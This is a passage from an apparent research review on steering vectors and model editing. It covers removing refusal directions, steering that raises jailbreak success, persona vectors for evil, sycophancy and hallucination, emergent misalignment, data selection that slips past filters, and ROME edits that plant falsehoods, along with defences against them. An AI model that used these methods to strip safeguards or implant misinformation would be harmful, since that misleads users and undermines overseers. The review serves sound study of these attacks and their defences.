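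For refusals from safety training, different statistical methods found distinct single directions that worked about equally well. For refusals that followed an instruction, removing even five directions together hardly affected Llama's refusals and made Qwen's responses incoherent. This may be related to Arditi and colleagues' finding that Llama 2's system prompt preserved many refusals after the direction was removed. But the new study also found that one direction could suppress refusals of harmful requests when the instruction was to refuse only those requests. An instruction to refuse everything held up better, though it isn't much use as a safeguard.

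### Safety lost by accident

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found that vectors for traits unrelated to refusal often changed it, which suggests that refusal is not separate from everything else in a model. They computed vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and a tendency to make things up, and applied them to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They then gave the models 100 harmful requests, both on their own and inside two simple jailbreak templates.

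Steering raised the success rate of these attacks by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50, depending on the trait and the model. Averaged over traits and steering strengths, the success rate changed by about 2 to 4 points for plain requests, depending on the model. With a jailbreak template, the average change ranged from 1 to 21 points and was generally larger in the bigger models.

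The effects were hard to guess from the names of the traits. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made models easier to exploit, as one might expect, since they make models more agreeable. But a vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights made models harder to exploit, so a safety measure based only on attack success would rate a more prejudiced model as safer. In the Qwen models, this vector also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, while a vector for a kind of self-awareness reduced these refusals and made attacks more successful.

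Even vectors built for practical purposes can have this effect. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that vectors learned from harmless data, for example to make a model more compliant or to make it write in JSON (a format for structured data), substantially increased the success of jailbreaks. In *STEERINGSAFETY*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested the side effects of five steering methods on three models. One intervention was designed to stop a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from contradicting the text it was given. It also left the model partly jailbroken, more openly biased and worse at moral judgements, even though it used a technique meant to limit side effects.

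Siu and colleagues also steered the models towards harmful answers. All three became more sycophantic, but the effect on open bias and moral judgement ranged from severe in Llama to negligible in Qwen. So a model that stops refusing harmful requests doesn't necessarily get worse in every other way.

*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) reports that steering a model in a random direction raised the probability of a harmful answer from 0 per cent to between 1 and 13 per cent. Vectors for innocuous features from a sparse autoencoder had a comparable effect, so knowing what a vector stands for did not make it safe to use.

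Over-refusal gives developers a legitimate reason to weaken refusal a little. For example, a model might decline to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested five steering methods on four models to see whether steering could correct such mistakes without making models answer harmful requests. To preserve ordinary refusal, they included harmful requests with proper refusals in the training examples. They did not release the steering vectors.

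The table gives each score before steering, in per cent, with the range of changes across the five methods in percentage points.

| Model | Harmless but alarming requests answered | Safe responses to plain harmful requests | Safe responses to harmful requests with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 84 (+4 to +10) | 97 (−10 to +1) | 55 (−30 to −19) |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 84 (+4 to +10) | 88 (−3 to +5) | 60 (−18 to −5) |
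| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 68 (+16 to +32) | 95 (−8 to +1) | 92 (−15 to −8) |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 63 (+9 to +18) | 92 (+4) | 60 (−16 to −10) |

Every method made every model less safe against jailbreaks, though the smallest loss, in Qwen, was not statistically significant. A developer who checked only the first two columns would probably still be satisfied, since the models became more helpful and mostly kept refusing plain harmful requests. The methods that most reduced over-refusal often lost the most safety. In the larger Llama model, the method that gained the most on alarming but harmless requests (10 points) also lost the most under jailbreaks (30 points).

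### Do the vectors overlap with refusal?

These accidents may happen because the vectors point partly along or against the refusal direction. A vector for sycophancy, for example, might partly encode compliance and so weaken refusal. Li and colleagues tested this in two ways.

They first measured each vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction and compared it with how much the vector changed the success of one type of jailbreak. In five of the six models, similarity accounted for 85 to 91 per cent of the variation in the vectors' effects. Attacks became less successful with vectors that pointed along the refusal direction and more successful with those that pointed against it. In the sixth and smallest model, similarity explained almost none of the variation. These correlations are striking, but each rests on few vectors (about nine per model, judging from the reported statistics).

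They then removed the refusal direction from each vector, instead of from the activations, before using it. This reduced the vectors' average accidental effect on safety by only 11 to 25 per cent, depending on the model. If refusal depended on that direction alone, the effect should have disappeared.

So the overlap predicts which vectors will do damage much better than it explains the damage. Li and colleagues suggest two reasons. Refusal may occupy several dimensions, so a vector at right angles to one refusal direction can still overlap with others. Or later layers may cause the corrected vector to affect refusal again. The first reason fits the findings that several distinct directions can control refusal, but none of these experiments has removed a whole refusal subspace from the vectors to see whether the side effects disappear.

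A larger refusal subspace would still not explain why random directions do harm. For a random direction in a space of d dimensions, the expected squared cosine with a subspace of k dimensions is

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2\theta] = \frac{k}{d}$$

In a model with 4,000 dimensions and a five-dimensional refusal subspace, an average of 1/800 of a random push's squared length lies in the subspace, or about 3.5 per cent of its length. That part is as likely to strengthen refusal as to weaken it. The models in *The Rogue Scalpel* gave no harmful answers before steering, so a push towards refusal could not lower the rate. Even so, the rate rose by up to 13 percentage points, which suggests that a large enough disturbance can disrupt refusal without being aimed at it.

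*Steering Externalities* and Goyal and Daumé suggest that another part of the explanation is how far a request lies from the boundary between refusal and compliance. In one of Goyal and Daumé's models, adding a jailbreak to harmful requests brought their activations much closer to those for harmless requests. A push towards compliance may therefore be too weak to make the model answer a plain harmful request but strong enough to make it answer one with a jailbreak. *Steering Externalities* describes this as a shrinking safety margin, and finds that steering also makes the model less likely to open with the words of a refusal.

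The logistic function allows a rough check. One of Goyal and Daumé's methods lowered the share of safe responses to jailbreaks from 55 to 27 per cent in the larger Llama model, which is a fall of about 1.2 in the underlying score. The same fall would lower the share for plain harmful requests from 97 to about 91 per cent, and they measured 93. For the smaller Llama model, the same calculation gives 85 per cent, and they measured 87. In both models, the push thus seems to have weakened refusal by about the same amount for both kinds of request, and the share for plain requests fell less because it started closer to 100 per cent.

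The calculation fails for the other two models. It predicts losses of about 9 points for Qwen and 6 for Gemma on plain harmful requests, but Qwen lost only 2 and Gemma gained 4. In these models, the training examples seem to have protected ordinary refusal. The calculation is crude because it treats all requests of one type as having the same score, but it shows why a model that still refuses plain requests may already have lost much of its protection.

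### Is weakening easier than strengthening?

Most of these experiments compare different requests, or interventions of different sizes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to match the two sides in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*. They asked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model a question with two possible answers and told it either to answer or to withhold the answer for safety reasons. Even when the model refused to give the correct answer, a simple probe could read it perfectly from the activations.

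The researchers then copied activations at a single position in the text from the answering run into the refusing one, which made the model give the correct answer every time. The reverse copy at one position never produced a refusal, and the model gave the correct letter half the time, which is no better than chance. The model refused only when the researchers copied activations at three positions. It then refused in 84 per cent of cases and never gave the correct answer.

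They repeated the experiment with an instruction to give the wrong letter instead of refusing. This time, copying at a single position worked perfectly in both directions, so the asymmetry doesn't arise with every instruction that overrides a correct answer. But unlike a wrong letter, a refusal has a different form from the correct answer, which could explain some of the difficulty of restoring refusal.

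Steering with an average vector had similar results in the same model. Adding the vector stopped all correct answers at a strength that did not yet reliably produce refusals, and the model refused in 84 per cent of cases only when the vector was four times as strong. In a Gemma 4 model, removing the vector could restore correct answers, but adding it produced almost no explicit refusals. In two larger Qwen models, neither adding nor removing the vector had much effect, although it distinguished answering from refusing just as clearly.

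These results seem to conflict with those of Arditi and colleagues, who produced refusals by adding a vector in all 13 of their models. The most likely reason is that the two teams studied different kinds of refusal. Arditi and colleagues used the difference between harmful and harmless requests, which safety training has taught models to treat differently. Liu and colleagues mostly used harmless questions with an instruction not to answer, and those refusals seem to have no simple direction. They also found a similar asymmetry for real harmful requests, but they describe those tests as weaker and less uniform.

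For a defender, a push that blocks a harmful answer without producing a refusal may be enough, because a garbled response to a request for a weapon is nearly as safe as a polite refusal. But the push would be of little use in a product if it also garbled harmless answers.

Reasoning may make refusals harder to remove. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) finds that reasoning models' written reasoning partly counteracts a push towards compliance. This effect weakens if the push can also change the reasoning.

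In these studies, weakening refusal is easier than strengthening it when the refusals come from safety training, the model answers without reasoning first, and the person weakening them has the weights. Under those conditions, one direction is often enough, and the model keeps nearly all its abilities. Refusal is harder to weaken when it follows a general instruction, or when the direction covers only one of the model's many reasons for refusing. Comparisons of refusal rates also exaggerate the advantage of weakening, because those rates start near their maximum and have little room to rise.

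Removing and strengthening refusals differ more consistently in their side effects. Removing a model's refusals lowers its scores by a point or two on some tests, while strengthening them with a constant vector makes the model refuse many harmless requests it used to answer. Accidental changes probably weaken refusal more often than they strengthen it. Vectors for unrelated traits can do either, but developers have more reason to use those that make a model compliant and agreeable, and these tend to weaken refusal. To become safer without becoming less useful, a model would have to get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and in the simple linear model, adding a constant vector cannot do that.

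## Persona vectors: one trait induced, suppressed and prevented

Developers want to keep refusal and attackers want to remove it, but the roles are reversed for flattery and dishonesty, which developers want to reduce and attackers may want to increase. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) presents a way to find a direction for such a trait using only a description of it. The researchers tested the method on two open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), and used the directions both to produce traits and to remove them.

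### From a description to a vector

Given a trait's name and a short description, an automated pipeline generates prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it, and the model responds to both. The researchers then compute a persona vector from the responses that show the trait and those that don't, in the same way as the refusal direction. Nobody has to collect contrasting examples by hand, so the method is as convenient for making a model deceitful as for making it honest.

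Anthropic concentrated on "evil", sycophancy and hallucination, and also tested politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. To check that the vectors control the traits, the researchers added them to the models' activations. The evil vector made the models talk about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made them invent information. The natural way to validate a vector for a bad trait is therefore to use it to make a model behave badly.

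Measuring how far the activations lie along a vector also shows when a trait is emerging. The researchers wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The vector became active before the model began its answer, so the measurement predicted what kind of answer the model would give.

The researchers also used the vectors to screen training data. From a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, they picked the samples whose activations suggested they were most likely to increase a trait. Models trained on these samples showed more of the trait than models trained on random ones, even after a language model filtered out samples that openly displayed it. Some requests for romantic or sexual roleplay, for example, activated the sycophancy vector. A developer can discard such samples, but someone trying to corrupt a model could use the same ranking to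 choose data that an ordinary filter would miss.

To test suppression, the researchers created training sets that give models bad traits. One consisted of maths problems with wrong answers, and training on it led to evil, sycophantic and hallucinated responses. Subtracting the matching vector while the trained model ran reduced the trait, but could also lower the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Protecting against these traits in this way can therefore damage the model's abilities, whereas the attacker's change in the refusal experiments did them very little damage.

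### Preventative steering

Anthropic found a less damaging way to protect a model, by steering it towards the unwanted trait during training. The developer computes the trait's vector, adds it to the activations while the model trains, and removes it afterwards. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs match the data, so if the data contain flattery, the weights normally change to produce it. The vector already shifts the activations towards flattery, so the weights need to change less.

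A toy model shows the logic. Suppose that the data call for a trait score of t, the weights contribute θ, and the added vector contributes s. Training minimises the squared error

$$(\theta + s - t)^2$$

which is zero when

$$\theta = t - s$$

If t is 3 and the developer adds no vector, the weights learn all 3. If the vector supplies 2, they learn 1, and if it supplies 3, they learn none of the trait. The developer then removes the vector, leaving only θ.

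If the developer instead subtracts the vector during training, so that s is −3, the weights have to learn 6 to match the data. Suppressing a trait during training would therefore strengthen it as soon as the suppression stopped. In this toy model, adding the vector protects the model during training but harms it during use. Real training is more complicated, because a vector affects more than one trait and a network can fit the same data in several ways.

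In Anthropic's experiments, preventative steering kept models behaving well after training on data that would otherwise have given them bad traits, with little or no loss on MMLU. The researchers compare it to a vaccine. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) point to a similar method, inoculation prompting, in their talk *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. Developers tell a model to misbehave during training, and it behaves better later without the instruction.

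Preventative steering is good evidence that finding a harmful direction can help defenders do more than subtract it. The method requires control over training, which a closed model's developer has but its users don't. If the model's weights are open, someone else can train it again without the vector. They can also add the vector while the model runs, because preventative steering makes the model less likely to express the trait but isn't meant to erase its representation of the trait.

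### A shared direction for misalignment

The bad maths answers are an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful or incorrect answers makes a model behave badly in general. Soligo and colleagues trained models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters on narrow data, such as subtly wrong medical advice, then asked them open-ended questions on other subjects. All the models became broadly misaligned, but their answers stayed coherent. One suggested that doctors perform unnecessary surgery to earn extra money.

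The researchers computed a misalignment vector in the same way as a persona vector, by comparing misaligned responses with aligned ones. Adding this vector to a 14-billion-parameter model induced the same kind of misbehaviour, and ablating it from misaligned models restored their alignment. A single vector also worked across models trained on different data, including insecure code, bad medical advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. The vectors from different misaligned models had cosine similarities above 0.8.

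That similarity is high, but it doesn't make the vectors identical. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, ablating one leaves 60 per cent of the other's length, since

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$$

The repair therefore seems not to require removing everything that distinguishes a misaligned model from an aligned one.

Ablation, which attackers use to remove a model's refusals, serves here as a defence. The experiment doesn't show that harm and repair are equally easy, because the researchers tested them with different operations on models in different states. They added the vector to create misbehaviour, but used ablation to undo a change that a small amount of training had recently made.

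Soligo and colleagues also investigated why so many models learn general misalignment instead of just the narrow task. They could train a model to give bad advice in only one area, but only by penalising changes in its behaviour elsewhere. The general solution fits the training data with a smaller change to the weights than the narrow one, and is less sensitive to disturbance. This may help defenders, since different kinds of bad data then leave a common trace. The researchers caution that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they haven't tested whether the measures can predict how a model will generalise. When Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) published the work as a conference paper under the same title, they presented the direction as a tool for monitoring and mitigation.

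### Vectors that work backwards

These experiments suggest that two-way control is common, but they mostly report averages, which can hide inputs on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked for such inputs in 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, using a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and a Qwen 1.5 model with 14 billion. They steered at seven strengths, from negative through zero to positive, and measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that showed the trait. They fitted a line to the results for each question, with an upward slope meaning that the vector works as intended.

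For every behaviour, the slopes varied widely between questions, and some were negative, meaning that adding the vector made the trait less likely. For several behaviours, almost half the questions had negative slopes. The test format explained part of this variation, but much of it remained unexplained. The models were generally easier to steer towards a trait when the matching answer was "Yes" than when it was "No", even though the researchers had balanced the position and wording of the answers.

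The linear model of steering can't produce this result, because it predicts the same change in score for every input. A more general approximation allows for it:

$$z(h + \alpha v) \approx z(h) + \alpha\, g(h) \cdot v + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, v^{\top} H(h)\, v$$

Here g(h) is the sensitivity of the score to each activation, and H(h) describes how that sensitivity changes as the activations move. Both depend on the input in a real network, whereas in the linear model g is the same for all inputs and H is zero. Where g(h)·v is negative, a small push along the vector lowers the score instead of raising it. The last term contains α squared, so it stays the same when the sign of α changes. Where that term is large, opposite pushes don't have opposite effects and may even change the score in the same direction.

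Inputs on which steering has the opposite of its intended effect cause problems for both attackers and defenders, but probably more for defenders. A defender has to choose a setting in advance that works for nearly every input, while an attacker who has the weights and wants one harmful answer can try both signs of the steering vector and keep the result that works.

Tan and colleagues found another limit that affects both sides. Vectors usually kept working when the researchers changed the prompt, but they tended to transfer less well when the new prompt had already changed the model's behaviour a lot. The relationship was weak, with correlations of −0.26 in one model and −0.46 in the other. This is still a drawback for steering, because people often want to push a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

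Later work has made some of this unreliability predictable. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering works better when the individual examples agree about the direction. The measure of agreement is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(d_i, v)$$

where d is the difference in activations for one pair of examples and v is the resulting steering vector. Steering also works better when the activations for the two opposing behaviours are more clearly separated. This fits West and Aydin's suggestion that a sharper separation makes a behaviour easier to control.

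### Which traits respond to steering

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no such relationship when they applied the persona-vector recipe to 50 behaviours in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The correlation between a vector's separation and its success was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. The two results may be compatible, because Bas and Novak tested only the size of the average difference between two groups of activations. That difference can be large even when the individual examples point in many directions.

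Their main finding is that success depends on the kind of behaviour. They compared steering with telling the same model to adopt a persona. A language model scored how well each response showed the trait, from 0 to 100.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception or power-seeking | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
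| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering changes a model's dispositions but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. The ranking needs replication, because archetypes and formatting habits ranked above personality and misalignment in their separate test of steering strength.

In that test, the trait grew stronger and then faded as the steering strength increased, while the quality of the answers fell throughout. Averaged over all trials, steered responses scored 44 for relevance to the question and 49 for coherence, while prompted responses scored about 80 and 88. These averages may include trials steered well past the best strength, so they probably overstate how much careful steering lowers quality.

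The researchers warn that attackers could use steering to misalign a model with few resources. Some of their results support this, notably for hallucination, where steering scored more than 60 points above prompting. On average, though, steering scored only about 2 points above an ordinary prompt at producing misaligned behaviour, so the vectors gave an attacker little that a written instruction wouldn't. The researchers tested only positive steering strengths, so their study shows which traits this method can add but not which it can suppress.

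Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 control methods on two Gemma 2 models, using up to 500 concepts and 11 measures of side effects. No activation steering method produced a concept more strongly than a good prompt without doing more damage overall. Subtracting averages, the calculation behind persona vectors, did particularly badly. In the smaller model, it raised a concept's expression by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered fluency by 0.26, while a prompt raised expression by 0.96 and lowered fluency by 0.01. Most of these concepts weren't personality traits, and traits may be easier to steer.

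### When the opposite push is not a mirror image

Yang and colleagues noticed that some weak pushes slightly improved a model's performance on tasks unrelated to the concept. To test whether any small disturbance would do this, they reversed the vectors and ran MMLU again on the smaller Gemma model. Some of the gains disappeared and others turned into losses, so the improvements depended on the direction of the push.

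The researchers call this an asymmetry, but only part of the result supports that description. Where a gain became a loss of the same size, the effect was symmetric. The gains that vanished are better evidence of asymmetry, because the original vector had an effect there and its opposite had almost none. The test also measured only a side effect on one benchmark in one small model, so it doesn't show whether the concepts themselves were easier to add than to suppress.

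People who need both ends of a trait can compute a separate vector for each end instead of reversing the sign of one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, describes later work that did this for psychology's five main personality dimensions, producing ten persona vectors. Five would have been enough if reversing a vector always produced a clean opposite.

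### Conformity: harmful and helpful revisions together

A vector that works in both directions may still control something broader than its user wants. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, studied models that change their answers under pressure from other models. A model answered a multiple-choice question, saw a summary in which several peers disagreed with it but gave no arguments, and answered again. A revision counts as harmful if the model abandons a correct answer and beneficial if it abandons a wrong one.

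A revision is harmful exactly when the original answer was right, so a developer who wants to block only harmful revisions needs to know whether the model's original answer was right. Hu measured how well models' confidence and activations distinguished their correct answers from their wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.89 across six model families.

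Hu then steered along a direction for correctness, which should raise or lower a model's trust in its own answer. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, strong steering towards self-trust reduced harmful revisions by 24 and 63 percentage points at two strengths, but it also reduced beneficial revisions by 13 to 31 points. At weaker settings, the two kinds of revision changed almost exactly together. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed no comparable effect, and moderate steering hardly changed how often it revised its answers.

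Hu concludes that steering can't prevent harmful conformity without also preventing beneficial conformity. Adding the refusal direction has a similar weakness, because it makes a model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Steering might still be worth using. Suppose peers disagree with the model on 100 questions, and the model was initially right on half of them. The weaker of the two strong pushes would prevent 12 harmful revisions and about 6 beneficial ones. At these rates, the push improves the final answers whenever the model starts out right on more than about 35 per cent of such questions. This holds even if every beneficial revision would have reached the correct answer, but it assumes that the push does no other damage.

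Steering the Qwen model the other way, towards conformity, could have almost no further effect, because without steering it already gave up 96 per cent of its correct answers and 98 per cent of its wrong ones when its peers disagreed. The larger effect of steering towards self-trust is therefore partly a ceiling effect, like the one that makes refusal look easier to remove than to strengthen.

In other models, very strong pushes in opposite directions had similar effects, which suggests that steering at these strengths was mostly disrupting the models. At the strongest setting in either direction, the Llama model made fewer harmful revisions, by 9 and 8 points. In a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, both extremes made harmful revisions more common, by 30 and 21 points, and its answers became less accurate.

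## Editing facts and arithmetic signs: when finding a behaviour gives control over it

Knowledge editing has a narrower aim than steering, because an edit should replace one fact and leave everything else unchanged. Barez and colleagues list editing as one way that understanding a model can support safety. Editing also tests an assumption behind the symmetry claim, that someone who has found where a model represents something can then change it.

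### A layer as a store of keys and values

The best-known editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), came from a search for where a model recalls facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) describe both the search and the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They searched using a procedure called causal tracing. Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, continues with "Seattle". The researchers added noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. They then ran the noisy version again, restored the original activations at one point in the network, and measured how much of the lost probability came back. Repeating this for every point shows which activations matter most for recalling the fact.

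Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations at a single point in the middle layers, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the part of each layer that processes one word fragment at a time, not from the part that moves information between fragments. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle layers take in a representation of a subject and add stored information about it.

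ROME therefore treats a matrix of weights W in one such layer as a store of keys and values. The key k is a vector that stands for a subject, and multiplying it by W gives a value v that carries the subject's properties:

$$Wk = v$$

To change a fact, the method computes the key k\* for the subject and a new value v\*. It then finds the matrix that returns v\* for k\* while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible:

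$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here C describes how keys vary together in ordinary text. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* confirms that the edit does its job, because the denominator cancels:

$$\hat{W}k_* = Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$$

The same multiplication shows what happens to another subject with key k. Its value changes by

$$\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

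In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix and all keys have length one, the fraction is the cosine similarity between the two keys. An edit can therefore also affect subjects with similar keys. A subject whose key has a similarity of 0.8 to the Space Needle's receives 80 per cent of the change, while one whose key is at right angles to it keeps its old value.

### No term for truth

The new fact enters the calculation only through v\*. ROME searches for the v\* that makes the model most likely to give the desired answer, with a penalty for changing how the model describes the subject in general. The calculation doesn't depend on whether that answer is true. Changing the Space Needle's location in the model from Seattle to Paris is the same operation as changing it back, with the cities exchanged.

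Meng and colleagues tested ROME mostly on false statements. A true statement may already be likely under the model, so getting the model to produce it proves little, whereas a suitable false statement starts out improbable. Their dataset, CounterFact, contains 21,919 such cases. In a test on 7,500 of them, ROME made GPT-2 XL assign a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one almost every time, and 96 per cent of the time when the researchers rephrased the prompt. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

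The researchers also tested the model on similar subjects for which the old answer was still right. After the ROME edit, the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the false one in 75 per cent of these cases, compared with 78 per cent before. Ordinary further training on the false statement inserted it just as reliably, but reduced this figure to 40 per cent.

Meng and colleagues warned that people could use direct editing to add malicious misinformation or bias to a model. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* that other researchers have since demonstrated harmful edits.

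ROME has limits that affect honest and malicious editors alike. It changes one fact at a time, and only in one direction, so editing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark. Later methods can change many facts together. Youssef and colleagues say editing takes little compute and has minimal side effects on other facts, but they attribute part of their success in detecting edits to a known flaw: edited models give the new answer an excessively high probability. Their experiments start from edits that had already worked, so they don't show how often editing fails.

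### Detecting and reversing edits

A developer with a trusted copy of the original weights can restore it. Youssef and colleagues studied a harder case, where the defender has only the edited model and doesn't know which fact someone changed. Their first method trains other weights in the model to produce the new answer from an edited matrix. After training on 600 edited matrices, it produced the new answer for 91 to 99 per cent of ROME edits, depending on the model. For kinds of fact absent from its training, it still succeeded at least 87 per cent of the time.

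The second method removes the edit without any training. It splits the edited matrix into a sum of simple pieces, ordered from largest to smallest, and leaves out the first k:

$$\tilde{W} = \sum_{i>k} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

ROME changes the matrix by adding a single rank-one component, which has to be large to override the old fact. In GPT-2 XL, the largest component of the edited matrix pointed in almost the same direction as the edit, with a similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit seemed to be spread over several of the largest components.

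At the best setting for each model, this recovered the original answer for 94 per cent of 310 edits in GPT-2 XL, 80 per cent in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63 per cent in Qwen 2.5. It was better at removing the new answer than at restoring the old one. The new answer remained in 1 to 6 per cent of cases in the first three models and about a quarter in Qwen. The researchers report that the method also works for other editing techniques and for several edits at once, but it relies on the edit being prominent in the matrix, so it might miss a subtler one.

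Neither method distinguishes a planted falsehood from a correction. Dropping the largest pieces would remove a developer's update about the current German chancellor as readily as a false edit, so someone could also use it to restore the outdated answer. Naming the new answer helps a defender more because it narrows down what to check, but a person still has to find out whether the answer is true.

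### Where a model stores a fact and where editing works

ROME edits the middle of the network because causal tracing pointed there, and Meng and colleagues found that edits did work best in that region on average. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether the same holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and found that many seemed to be stored outside the layers that ROME and its successor edit. They then inserted a false answer for each fact at nine different layers, and scored each edit by how much of the possible gain in probability it achieved:

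$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Tracing a fact to a layer barely helped predict how well an edit at that layer would score. At ROME's usual layer, the correlation between tracing results and edit scores was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

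These figures might exaggerate the point, because ROME scored above 96 per cent on average at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the test with four editing methods and five editing tasks. The choice of layer then explained only 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing still never added more than 3.2 points. Knowing where tracing placed a fact was almost no help in strengthening or erasing a fact the model had already learned, which were two of the five tasks.

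Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a subject builds up gradually across layers, so a change at one layer can override what several others contribute. On this view, a given fact is stored in some of the many layers that could store it. Similarly, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* finds that different prompts produce steering vectors that point in different directions but work about equally well.

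In this experiment, editing worked without help from localisation, even at layers where tracing had found little. An attacker therefore wouldn't need the tracing results to plant a falsehood, and keeping them secret would protect very little. Hase and colleagues still think interpretability will probably improve editing at some point, and they acknowledge that any improvement could also help people insert harmful beliefs. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) cites their result as a further reason to try ROME on several sets of weights across the layers of Mamba, a model with a different architecture, instead of trusting localisation alone.

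### One wrong sign

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) report the opposite problem. They could locate a decision in every model but could not always change it. They studied sign errors, in which a model writes a minus for a plus or vice versa but calculates everything else correctly.

One of their tasks was to compute the determinant of a four-by-four matrix, a single number that a solver can obtain by adding and subtracting four terms in turn. In one problem, the correct sum was 345 − 160 − 120 + 18 = 83. Qwen 2.5 wrote a minus in front of the third term where the rule requires a plus. Because that term was already negative, the extra minus turned −120 into +120, and the model answered 323. The other task was integration by parts, a calculus technique whose formula introduces a new minus each time a solver applies it:

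$$\int u\,dv = uv - \int v\,du$$

Five open-weight models with 14 to 72 billion parameters worked through thousands of such problems. The researchers selected 1,528 solutions with a sign error and 1,725 correct ones for comparison. They used 1,000 of these solutions to choose which layers to change, then finalized their predictions before scoring the other 2,253. Twenty-three of the 29 predictions held.

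To examine a decision, they gave the model its own solution up to the sign in question. They then measured the sign's lead, meaning the score the model gives the sign it wrote minus the score it gives the other one. A lead of L corresponds to odds of

$$e^{L} : 1$$

between the two signs. Estimating the lead at every layer shows when the model settles on a sign. Among errors with a clear enough lead, 70 to 100 per cent peaked in the last quarter of the network, depending on the model and task, and correct signs mostly peaked there too. The last quarter is a loose location, since any model has to settle on its next word fragment by the end, but the researchers also identified a few layers in each model that contributed most.

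### Stamps and amplifiers

Agarwal and colleagues compared what each of these layers contributes when the model writes a minus with what it contributes when the model writes a plus. A layer they call a stamp pushes towards minus in both cases, whatever the problem requires, while one they call an amplifier pushes towards whichever sign the model is already about to write.

Qwen's main layers are stamps, but its correct plus signs remain because another layer counteracts them. Llama's main layer is an amplifier. One Gemma layer acts as a stamp in determinant errors and as an amplifier elsewhere. Phi has both kinds of layer, and Mistral's layers are hard to classify.

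The researchers found no layer that clearly stamped a plus. They suggest that models learn to predict a minus because mathematical texts mark negative numbers with a sign and usually leave positive ones unmarked. Consistent with this, one of Qwen's stamps was already present before the model's chat training, and wrong minus signs outnumber wrong plus signs by about two to one in the pool of errors.

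### Removing the minus

The researchers then tried to change the signs. They computed a direction d, of length one, from the difference between the model's output weights for minus and for plus, and altered the outputs h of two of the chosen layers in each model:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot d)\,d$$

With α = 1, this is ablation. With larger values it goes further, as multiplying both sides by d shows:

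$$h' \cdot d = (1 - \alpha)(h \cdot d)$$

At α = 3, the strongest setting in this experiment, each layer's push along d becomes twice as strong and points the other way.

This intervention flipped 294 of 923 wrong minus signs to plus, while a random change of the same size flipped one. Of the 294 flips, 273 corrected an error and 21 changed a sign that had been right. It also flipped 539 of 1,239 minus signs in correct solutions. The table gives the percentages for determinants first, then integration.

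| Model | Wrong minus signs flipped | Correct minus signs broken | Correct plus signs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 39 / 54 | 59 / 37 | 10 / 0 |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 34 / 76 | 63 / 75 | 79 / 93 |
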